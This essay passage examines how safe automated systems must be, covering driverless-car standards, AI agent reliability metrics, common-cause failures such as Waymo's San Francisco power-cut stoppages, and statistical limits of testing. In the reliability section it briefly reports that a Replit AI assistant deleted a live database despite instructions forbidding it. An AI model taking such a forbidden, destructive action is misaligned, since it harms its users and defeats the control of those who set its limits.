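A German government ethics commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, proposed a different test. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) says governments should license automated systems only if they promise at least "a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which it calls "a positive balance of risks". Some unavoidable risk is acceptable if the overall balance is good. The commission adds that introducing such systems may even be ethically required where they could prevent harm.

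These rules are recommendations without legal force, as Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017), a law firm's summary, points out. They also don't exclude bad drivers from the comparison. If human driving means all the driving that people do, the equivalent test in the refund shop would compare the new agent's 15 errors with the average clerk's 20, and the agent would pass. It would fail a test like the British one, which would compare it with the attentive clerk's 12.

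The balance of risks is about the total, but the commission does not think only the total matters. It prohibits offsetting one victim against another in an unavoidable accident, though it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. It also says that those who create the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". That rule concerns what a car does in an emergency, but a similar worry arises when a whole fleet changes who gets hurt.

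### Fewer injuries in total, more for some people

Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, 70 of them in cars and 30 walking or cycling. Driverless cars then take over all the driving, cover the same distance and injure 60 people a year, 20 of them in cars and 40 walking or cycling. Total injuries have fallen by 40%, so the balance of risks is positive. But the risk to pedestrians and cyclists has risen by a third, and those who never ride in a car don't benefit from the lower risk to people who do.

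The Department for Transport says that better road safety overall should not come at any group's expense. Its draft principle is less strict, requiring vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". In this invented city the increase would presumably count as disproportionate, but a rise of 3% might not. PACTS (2024), a briefing from the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, described an earlier government plan for a principle without that qualification, which would aim to prevent any adverse effect on vulnerable road users. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, a law firm's response, make a similar complaint about another draft principle, under which vehicles should be "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and others at risk. They consider this weaker than requiring the standard of a careful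 and competent driver.

A system can also reduce injuries overall and still fail where almost any person would succeed. One study found that Waymo's driverless taxis had fewer crashes than human drivers (see "Do driverless cars meet the standard?"). Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* objects that the study counted only collisions, leaving out incidents in which Waymo cars passed school buses, blocked emergency vehicles or parked in bike lanes. Human drivers do some of these things too, but a car that holds up an ambulance may do serious harm without hitting anyone, and a comparison of crash rates would miss that harm.

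Someone who cares only about total harm can reply that an injury hurts just as much whatever caused it. If the machine injures fewer people than human drivers do, rejecting it for its silly mistakes means accepting more injuries of the kind human drivers cause. I think this is a good objection to requiring that the machine succeed wherever any human would have, since no human driver meets that standard either.

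It has less force against the narrower demand that the machine succeed where a competent person nearly always does. People rely on that competence. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing because she expects an approaching driver to stop if there is plenty of time, and she can't protect herself from a car that occasionally doesn't. UN Regulation No. 157 comes close to this demand because its test is whether the car could have prevented a particular crash, and a good record elsewhere does not make up for failing that test.

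The total number of injuries also depends on how much the machines drive. If driverless cars injure 10% fewer people per mile but travel 20% more miles, injuries rise by 8%, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Streetsblog USA cites a report that Waymo's taxis spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than human-driven Uber and Lyft cars. Driverless cars can therefore match a careful driver on every mile and still fall short of the British aim of making the roads safer overall.

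### The same duty of care

A driver who runs a red light and hits somebody can't excuse himself by pointing out that he stopped at the previous thousand. On every journey, he owes other people a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them.

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue that a machine driver should owe the same duty of care as a human driver. If a person would have been negligent in driving as the computer did, the law should treat the computer's driving as negligent and hold the manufacturer liable. A low average crash rate would not be a defence, just as a clean licence does not excuse a person's negligent driving.

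This would also simplify claims. Someone who sues over a defective product may have to show what was wrong with its design, which for driving software could mean paying experts to examine code and test data. If she instead had to show that the car drove carelessly, she could use the same kinds of evidence as in a claim against a human driver, such as video and witnesses.

If Uber's test car in Tempe had been running with nobody in the driver's seat, a court applying Koopman and Widen's test could have asked whether an attentive driver would have avoided hitting Elaine Herzberg. The car's 72 trouble-free trips along the same route would not have settled that question.

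Making manufacturers pay for negligent harm need not keep a safer fleet off the road. Human drivers already pay for such harm through insurance. If the fleet drives carelessly less often than people do, the total bill should be smaller, although one company would have to pay it and would presumably pass it on to customers.

A harder problem is that machines can do things people can't. Suppose a car's radar detects a cyclist in fog so thick that even a careful person couldn't have seen him, and the car hits him anyway. A test of human care would excuse the car, so the human duty of care works best as a minimum. A court could instead ask what a reasonable driver with radar would have done, which seems fairer to the cyclist, but then the comparator is no longer an actual human.

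### How high should the bar be?

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared allowing automated cars onto the road once they are slightly safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. It concluded that waiting would usually lead to more deaths, because crashes that the imperfect cars could have prevented would go on killing people.

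Suppose 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and cars that are 10% safer than average could take over half of the driving. If they replaced average drivers, they would save 50 lives a year, so waiting ten years to deploy them would mean 500 more deaths. If the cars also improved while in use, early deployment would save still more lives.

How much self-driving cars reduce crashes depends on which drivers they replace. Suppose the average driver causes 20 crashes over some distance and an attentive driver causes 12, the same ratio as for the clerks. A car that is 10% safer than average causes 18. If it mostly replaces drunk or exhausted drivers, it prevents more than two crashes over that distance, but if it mostly replaces attentive ones, crashes rise by half. Supporters of early deployment could answer that the first cars should therefore go where bad driving is common, such as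 on late-night journeys home from bars, and I find that more persuasive than delaying all of them.

The Department for Transport argues similarly against requiring more than careful and competent driving. It expects a higher standard to delay deployment and its safety benefits. It also notes that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that people suggested many of the same behaviours for one as for careful and competent driving. One respondent to its earlier call for evidence feared that an overcautious car might provoke other drivers to drive aggressively. techUK, whose members have a commercial interest in deployment, supports the draft standard and calls it "genuinely demanding". PACTS, whose concern is road safety, also considered the Act's standard a high bar.

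In support of automated vehicles, the department says that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020. Like the figure for pilot error in aviation, this percentage doesn't count the accidents that people prevented, so it can't show that a particular machine would do better.

Critics think the human record is too low a standard. Some respondents told the department that requiring careful and competent driving isn't ambitious enough given what the technology could do. Streetsblog USA questions whether robotaxis should be compared with drivers at all. It cites the transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers, and argues that investing in public transport would save more lives. Supporters of early deployment can reply that a robotaxi should be compared with the human taxi driver it replaces.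 That is fair if the passenger would have taken a taxi anyway, but some passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

Public opinion in Britain is mixed. When the previous government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one, so the 39% cannot all be counted as wanting more safety. Respondents were also self-selected, so the percentages are a poor guide to the views of the wider public. In the department's workshops, support for the standard was moderate, and participants accepted it more readily once they understood that it was above the level of the average driver.

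The department also cites a DG Cities report, *Safety first?*, which found that setting the safety standard above the level of careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support, even though safety was not a priority for many of those surveyed. This is a practical problem for early deployment, because the cars can't save lives if people refuse to use them. But the finding doesn't show that the extra safety is worth the delay, since people who say they want a safer car may not be thinking about those who get hurt in the meantime.

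Wanting more than average safety can also be reasonable. In the example above, a driver who is always sober and attentive would cause 12 crashes, while the car that is 10% safer than average would cause 18. She would be right to refuse the car for her own journeys, even if it would make the country as a whole safer.

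## Why is a good average not enough?

An agent that gets 15 of every 1,000 refund requests wrong does better on average than a clerk who gets 20 wrong. But its mistakes might cost £5 or £500 each, and they might all involve one kind of request or be spread across many. It might make a mistake every other day for months, or none until a Saturday afternoon when it refuses everyone. A clerk who checks the agent's work can handle many of these problems as they arise, by questioning an odd refund or switching the agent off. Without her, the shop has to know beforehand what kinds of failure to expect.

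### Dependability

Computer engineers call this broader quality dependability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives an older definition, the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". A good record isn't enough to justify trust, since an agent that made no mistakes in its first week may have been lucky. The paper's newer definition provides a test, which is whether a system avoids failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable".

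Avižienis and colleagues say that a system should be dependable enough for how much people rely on it. That reliance increases when the shop removes its clerk.

They also distinguish errors from failures. A failure occurs when users receive incorrect service, whereas an error is a wrong state inside the system, which may never affect them. A wrong proposal that the clerk catches is therefore an error but not a failure.

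Dependability in this sense has several attributes, and we can learn almost nothing about most of them from the percentage of correct decisions. Reliability means that a system keeps providing correct service, and availability means that it is ready to do so. An agent that decides 99.9% of requests correctly but is offline every Monday morning is reliable while it runs, but not very available. Safety means that the system has no catastrophic consequences, integrity means that it is not improperly altered, and maintainability means that it can be repaired and modified.

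### Consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply this thinking to software agents. They surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control, and found four recurring concerns. They use "reliability" to cover all four, so their term is broader than the attribute of the same name above.

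Consistency means behaving the same way when the same task comes up again under the same conditions. An agent is inconsistent if two customers return the same lamp for the same reason and it refunds only one of them.

Robustness means continuing to work when conditions change. Customers may write "it arrived cracked" or "it was broken when I opened the box", and the warehouse may change its date format without notice. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1.

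A predictable system can recognise when it is likely to fail. If it reports low confidence in the decisions it gets wrong, the shop has a chance to intervene.

Rabanser and colleagues call the fourth dimension "safety", by which they mean only that failures do limited harm when they happen. They mention that an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In a tally of successes and failures, that deletion would count the same as a badly formatted reply.

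If an agent gets one task in ten wrong and nobody can predict which one, Rabanser and colleagues think it may still make a useful assistant, but that it may be unacceptable when it works alone.

### Two agents that are right 80% of the time

Two agents can have the same average but fail in different ways. Agent A always solves the same 80% of the tasks and never solves the others, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task. If each agent attempts each task once, both will score about 80%, and nobody can tell from the score which agent is which.

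Running every task several times reveals the difference. Let p be the share of runs in which an agent solves a particular task. Rabanser and colleagues measure what they call outcome consistency by working out

(2p − 1)²

for each task and taking the mean over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task that the agent always solves or never solves therefore scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0.

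For agent A, p is 1 on some tasks and 0 on the others, so its score is 1 on every task and 1 overall. For agent B, p is 0.8 on every task, so its score is 0.6², or 0.36, the lowest possible for an agent with 80% accuracy.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks solved in all five of five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 80% | over 99.9% |

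Pass@k measures how often an agent succeeds in at least one of k runs, and pass^k measures how often it succeeds in all of them. A salesman can demonstrate agent B on practically any task by rerunning it until it works. For a shop that wants the same request handled properly every time, the relevant figure is agent B's pass^5, which is 33%.

Agent A is easier to use without supervision. Suppose the 20% of requests it gets wrong are the ones that come with a photograph. The shop can send those to its clerks and let the agent handle the rest. The agent then makes no mistakes, and the clerks have 80% less work. No such rule works for agent B, because it is equally likely to get any request wrong. Whichever 20% of requests the shop sends to the clerks, the agent still gets 20% of the rest wrong. Somebody has to check all of the agent's work to catch those mistakes, so the shop still has to supervise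 it.

But somebody first has to discover what agent A's failures have in common. If it fails on the same requests each time and nobody can work out why, the shop can't recognise tomorrow's failures in advance.

The shop could improve agent B, but not agent A, by running it five times on each request and taking the majority decision. If the only possible decisions are to pay or refuse, and the runs are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. The shop could also act only when all five runs agree, and send the other requests to clerks. The agent would then make about three mistakes in every 10,000 requests, but the clerks would still have two-thirds of the work. Real runs of the same model probably aren't independent, because it will tend to repeat some of its mistakes. Repetition also works only if the system can wait for all the answers before it acts, so a car can't use it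 to cross a junction.

### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents talk to users, change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

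Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero where possible. They also rephrased every instruction five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and they used a language model to judge whether the agent had broken rules such as the requirement to check a customer's identity.

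Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, but its components differed a good deal.

| Property | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Calibration (stated confidence matches the success rate) | Noticeably better |
| Breaking rules in customer service | Much less frequent |
| Coping with rephrased instructions | Modestly better, with large differences between models |
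| Coping with tool faults and changed formats | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Discrimination (more confident when right than when wrong) | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Outcome consistency | Still low, with no reliable improvement across both task sets |

The agents handled broken tools better than reworded requests, the reverse of what one would expect from a person. They also tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. This variation may not matter to a customer, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

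Discrimination matters more than calibration to a shop that wants to remove its clerks. If agent B reports 80% confidence on every request and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop decide which requests to send to a person. To measure discrimination, Rabanser and colleagues take every pair of one success and one failure and count how often the agent was more confident about the success, a test on which agent B would do no better than guessing.

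The study's overall predictability score partly hides this problem. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Agent B's gap is 0.2 when it succeeds and 0.8 when it fails, so its score is 1 − (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64) = 0.84. That looks respectable, even though the agent's confidence is useless for sorting requests. The section "Does medical AI meet it when no clinician checks the result?" covers systems that hand doubtful cases to a person.

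The safety results are more encouraging. The most capable models from each company broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. But the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount of money, so these results are only partly reassuring for the refund shop.

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are on average, and subtracts the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with low-severity violations on 10% of tasks scores 0.975, the same as an agent with high-severity violations on 2.5% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters, but their safety score is itself an average. A shop that could survive many small mistakes but not one huge one would need to look at each violation.

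Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. The formula for consistency may also explain part of this result. A model that never solves a task scores 1 on it, while a better model that solves it half the time scores 0, so a model's score can fall as it improves. Newer models may still be more useful despite the low scores. But the scores do show that the models don't yet succeed regularly enough on many tasks for someone to stop checking.

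Twenty-six customer-service tasks is also a small sample. The researchers used only one scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, for each set of tasks, and they warn that other scaffolds could give quite different results. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Running each task only five times also overstates an erratic agent's score, because the agent will sometimes succeed all five times by luck. Agent B would average about 0.49 in such a test, although its true score is 0.36.

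### Long tasks

Most jobs have more than one step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing a job with 100 independent steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete the job 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time, which means one mistake in 10,000 steps instead of one in 100.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent notices its own mistakes and corrects them, as people often do. It also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly. If they all occurred in the same 1% of jobs, the agent would complete the other 99% without a mistake. But an early mistake can cause later ones, for example if the agent opens the wrong customer's file and works from it for the rest of the job.

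METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR also estimates an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

If a model had the same chance of failing in each minute of work, its chance of completing a task of length t would be 0.5 raised to the power t/h, where h is its 50% horizon. That chance is 80% when t is about 0.32h, so the model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the formula gives these results.

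| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

A model that can complete half of all ten-hour tasks could be very useful if somebody checks its results. Without that check, a company that can accept one failure in 100 could give it only tasks that take nine minutes or less.

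Real models may not fail at a constant rate. If a model's 80% horizon is well below a third of its 50% horizon, it fails on short tasks more often than a constant rate would imply, probably because some kinds of task are hard for it however short they are. Shortening the tasks would then help less than the table suggests, and keeping those kinds of task away from the model would help more. A 50% horizon doesn't show which kinds they are. It also doesn't show whether the model resembles agent A or agent B, because the model could always complete the same half of the tasks of that length or complete each of them half the time.

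### When many copies fail together

Companies usually run many copies of the same system. Suppose a firm has 1,000 driverless taxis, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any given day. On average, one taxi breaks down per day.

If the taxis break down independently, the firm will have no breakdowns on about 37% of days, and the worst day in ten years will probably bring about six. A couple of tow trucks can deal with that. But suppose that anything that stops one taxi, such as a faulty software update, stops them all. The firm then goes almost three years, on average, between breakdowns, but each one stops all 1,000 taxis on the same day. The average is still one a day, and each taxi is as reliable as before, but no sensible number of tow trucks would be enough.

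This is a common-cause failure, where one fault or event makes many copies of a system fail together. Human drivers can also fail together, as when a snowstorm stops every driver in a city. But they learned separately and differ in their habits, while copies of a driving program share nearly everything. Likewise, if the refund agent misreads a new date format, it will misread it for every customer, whereas a few of the clerks would probably have noticed.

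Common-cause failures can also overwhelm the fallback. A remote operator who helps one car at a time is a good fallback when problems occur independently. If hundreds of cars need help at once, most have to wait, however good the operator is.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Videos showed some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of junctions.

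Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction without working traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars on the road. The checks had worked during smaller power cuts.

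Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's public utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The first lights failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the remote workers fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 pm.

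By the regulator's definition, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so dividing the total by the number of dark junctions would not give a failure rate.

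The SFCTA, the county transportation authority, instead reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar number. Since Waymo counted only 829 cars in the area, that figure probably includes repeated stops by the same cars.

Waymo says its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Someone who tested one car at one dark junction would probably have concluded that it coped well. The trouble arose because one event left many cars needing help at the same time, all from the same group of remote workers. Waymo said in March 2026 that it employed 70 of these workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED.

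A queue of cars waiting for remote help can grow quickly. Waymo has not published its figures, so these numbers are invented. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another 15 minutes. Requests have risen to only two and a half times their usual rate, but the typical wait has gone from seconds to many minutes.

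The delays affected people who had never chosen to ride in a Waymo. According to the SFCTA, at least three of the cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A city 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, KQED reports. The hotline was another fallback for stalled cars, and the same event had overloaded it.

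The dark traffic lights would have caused severe congestion even without Waymo's cars. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city advised people to stay at home. But human drivers at a dark junction decide for themselves when to go, so they don't all wait for one office to answer. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the cars and their remote helpers treat each vehicle as independent.

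Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights also sets off an internal alert. These measures address the cause of the December stoppages, but a different event could still make many cars ask for help at once.

On 4 July 2026, San Francisco had another mass stoppage, this time without a power cut. More than 100,000 people gathered on the waterfront for fireworks, and several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some ran out of battery, and that some removals took three to four hours because tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic. The mayor asked the state to make companies show through testing that their cars can handle large public events. Such a test would have to involve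 many cars at once, since a single car doesn't create a queue.

### People are inconsistent too

If the standard is human performance, it seems unfair to ask a machine to be more consistent than people are. A clerk, for example, may refuse a claim on Friday afternoon that she would have paid on Monday morning.

The average clerk in the earlier example got 20 requests in 1,000 wrong, mostly when she was tired. If tiredness affects all requests equally, she gets each one right 98% of the time and scores (2 × 0.98 − 1)², or about 0.92, for consistency. An agent that replaces her doesn't need a score of 1. If it matches her accuracy and scores 0.92, its inconsistency alone is no reason to reject it.

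Human clerks are inconsistent too, but their mistakes are less likely than an agent's to come all at once, because one clerk's bad day doesn't affect the others. Organisations have also had a long time to adapt to human inconsistency, with shift limits, second opinions and complaints desks. These measures work because people's lapses follow familiar patterns, such as making more mistakes at the end of a double shift. A shop organised around clerks has no procedure for an agent that handles a request well but fails when a customer rewords it.

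### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that we still need to measure reliability separately from capability, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Capability guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent.

The objection is somewhat stronger for consistency than they allow. An agent with average accuracy a has a consistency score of at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, the score can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so average accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. At 99% the minimum is 0.96, and at 99.9% it is above 0.99. The difference between agents like A and B therefore becomes too small for many shops to care about long before an agent is perfect.

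Rabanser and colleagues also expect models to remain imperfect because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. That reason matters little for the refund shop, whose requests don't get harder when researchers publish a new test. An agent could become accurate enough for refunds while still failing at many other tasks.

A shop with a very accurate agent can worry less about consistency, but it still has to find out about the other problems. All 1,000 taxis could stop together even though each one worked on 99.9% of days. An accuracy of 99.9% also doesn't limit how bad the remaining mistakes are. And that figure applies to particular conditions, so accuracy may be much lower when the warehouse changes its software or the power fails.

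### Consistently wrong

An agent can be consistent and still make the wrong decisions. One that refuses every claim scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that correctly pays everyone except customers who write in Polish.

For those customers, a consistent agent is worse than an erratic one. If agent B wrongly refuses a claim, the customer can apply again and will probably succeed, but agent A will give her the same answer every time. Agent A's mistakes all affect the same people, much as in the city where driverless cars reduced injuries overall but hurt more pedestrians. A shop that prefers agent A because its failures are regular therefore needs to find the requests it gets wrong and give them to a clerk.

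Consistent mistakes are easier to find, because anyone who repeats the request will see the same result. They are also easier to fix, since one correction can cover every case of the same kind. But if nobody looks for them, an agent that works alone will keep making them for as long as it runs, and so will every copy.

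## How can anyone show that the standard is met?

Before the refund shop lets its agent work without the clerk, it needs evidence of how well the agent will do alone. The shop can try the agent on many requests and count the mistakes. If the agent gets 40 in every 1,000 wrong, the shop will find this out within a few hundred requests. Rarer mistakes take longer to find, and fatal crashes are so rare that a company could test a few self-driving cars for years without seeing one, even if the cars weren't safe enough.

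### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an agent fails on a share r of requests, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Its chance of handling n requests without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1%, its chance of handling 300 without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and if r is higher, the chance is even lower. A shop that sees the agent handle 300 requests correctly in a row can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time.

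To get the length of the test for any other failure rate, set the chance of passing to 5% and solve for n:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

The top of this fraction is about −3, and for small r the bottom is about −r, so

n ≈ 3 / r

Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 requests takes about 3,000 requests without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million.

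This is the minimum length for the test. If the agent makes one mistake, the shop needs about 4.7/r requests instead of 3/r, and if it makes two, the shop needs about 6.3/r. Good agents will often make at least one mistake. An agent that fails on 0.5% of requests, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 requests without one.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this rule to cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far a company's cars would have to drive without a single death for it to claim, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

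A stricter comparison requires more driving. If careful and competent drivers caused 40% fewer deaths than average drivers, as the attentive clerks made 40% fewer mistakes than the average clerk, the company would need to drive about 460 million miles.

The test gets much longer if people die during it. Suppose a company's cars kill people at the same rate as human drivers, and the company wants to measure that rate to within 20%. The margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so the company would need to observe 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock did the same calculations for injuries and crashes.

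| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

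The last row allows a one in five chance that the test misses the improvement. The smaller the difference between the cars and human drivers, the more miles the test needs. Confirming a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Meanwhile, the human rate changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot establish by test driving alone, before release, that their cars are safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. A large fleet makes the problem easier. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks. At the same pace, a fleet of 3,000, about the size of Waymo's in March 2026, would take five months. But a company then has to put thousands of cars on the road to get the evidence that would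 justify putting them there. (The section "Do driverless cars meet the standard?" covers how far driverless cars have actually driven.)

### Older results about software

Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software more than 20 years earlier, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of about ten billion hours before it fails. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

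They also considered whether programmers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failing on any given input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

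Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

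Littlewood and Strigini also asked how far someone should trust a program that has never failed. They showed that if it has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a month without a wrong refund, the shop should therefore estimate a one in two chance that its agent will go the next month without one, and a one in 13 chance that it will go the next year without one.

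Both papers assume that failures occur at a constant rate and that the test resembles real use. They argue that testing can't show that aircraft software is reliable enough, not that the software is unreliable. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can feasibly collect. They deny having set a general limit of one in 10,000 or 100,000, although people have cited their earlier work as setting one.

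The refund shop is in a better position to test its system than an aircraft maker. Butler and Finelli considered a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second. They calculated that if a system received only one input a day and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 1.3 years instead of more than a million. The shop could also run its agent on 100,000 old requests quickly. However, somebody has to decide whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli say often takes much longer than running the program. At two minutes per request, the clerk would need over 3,300 hours to check them all.

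### Updates and changing conditions

A test provides direct evidence only about the version of the software tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises that evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same version, and that each new version of a car's software needs some road testing. If the refund shop handles 3,000 requests between updates, even a perfect record will only just support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 before a new version replaces the agent.

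Most updates probably change little, so ignoring all the old evidence seems excessive. But a small change can do a lot of damage. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the program for a long time afterwards.

The work can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose the agent gets 1% of ordinary requests wrong, but 20% of those about gifts, because the person complaining isn't the one who paid. Its error rate is 1.4% in March, when 2% of requests are about gifts, and 6.7% in January, when 30% are. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The shop can reweight its test results for the new mix of requests only if it has counted gift requests separately.

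### What would have happened without the supervisor?

When a supervisor is present, a test measures the person and the machine together. Kalra and Paddock noted that developers almost always tested their self-driving cars with trained operators ready to take over. If an operator brakes in time, nobody knows for certain whether the car would have stopped by itself.

Counting the supervisor's interventions doesn't solve this. The refund clerk catches 30 of the agent's 40 errors per 1,000 requests, so a shop that counts only her corrections will put the agent's error rate at 3% instead of 4%. She may also correct some decisions that were right. An operator in a car often takes over as a precaution, which makes the car look worse than it is.

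*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulates the few seconds after an operator takes over, as if the software had kept control. Each simulation starts from a record of what the car and other road users did up to that moment, and Waymo checks the result for collisions and near misses. Engineers use individual simulations to improve the software, and the combined results to estimate how the cars would perform without an operator.

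These simulations are more realistic than invented ones because they start from real events. But the other road users were reacting to the operator's driving, so Waymo has to predict how they would have reacted to the software's. The simulated car must also behave like the real one, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives the example of hard braking. A simulation of a few seconds is long enough to reveal a collision, but too short to reveal that the car would have blocked a junction for half an hour.

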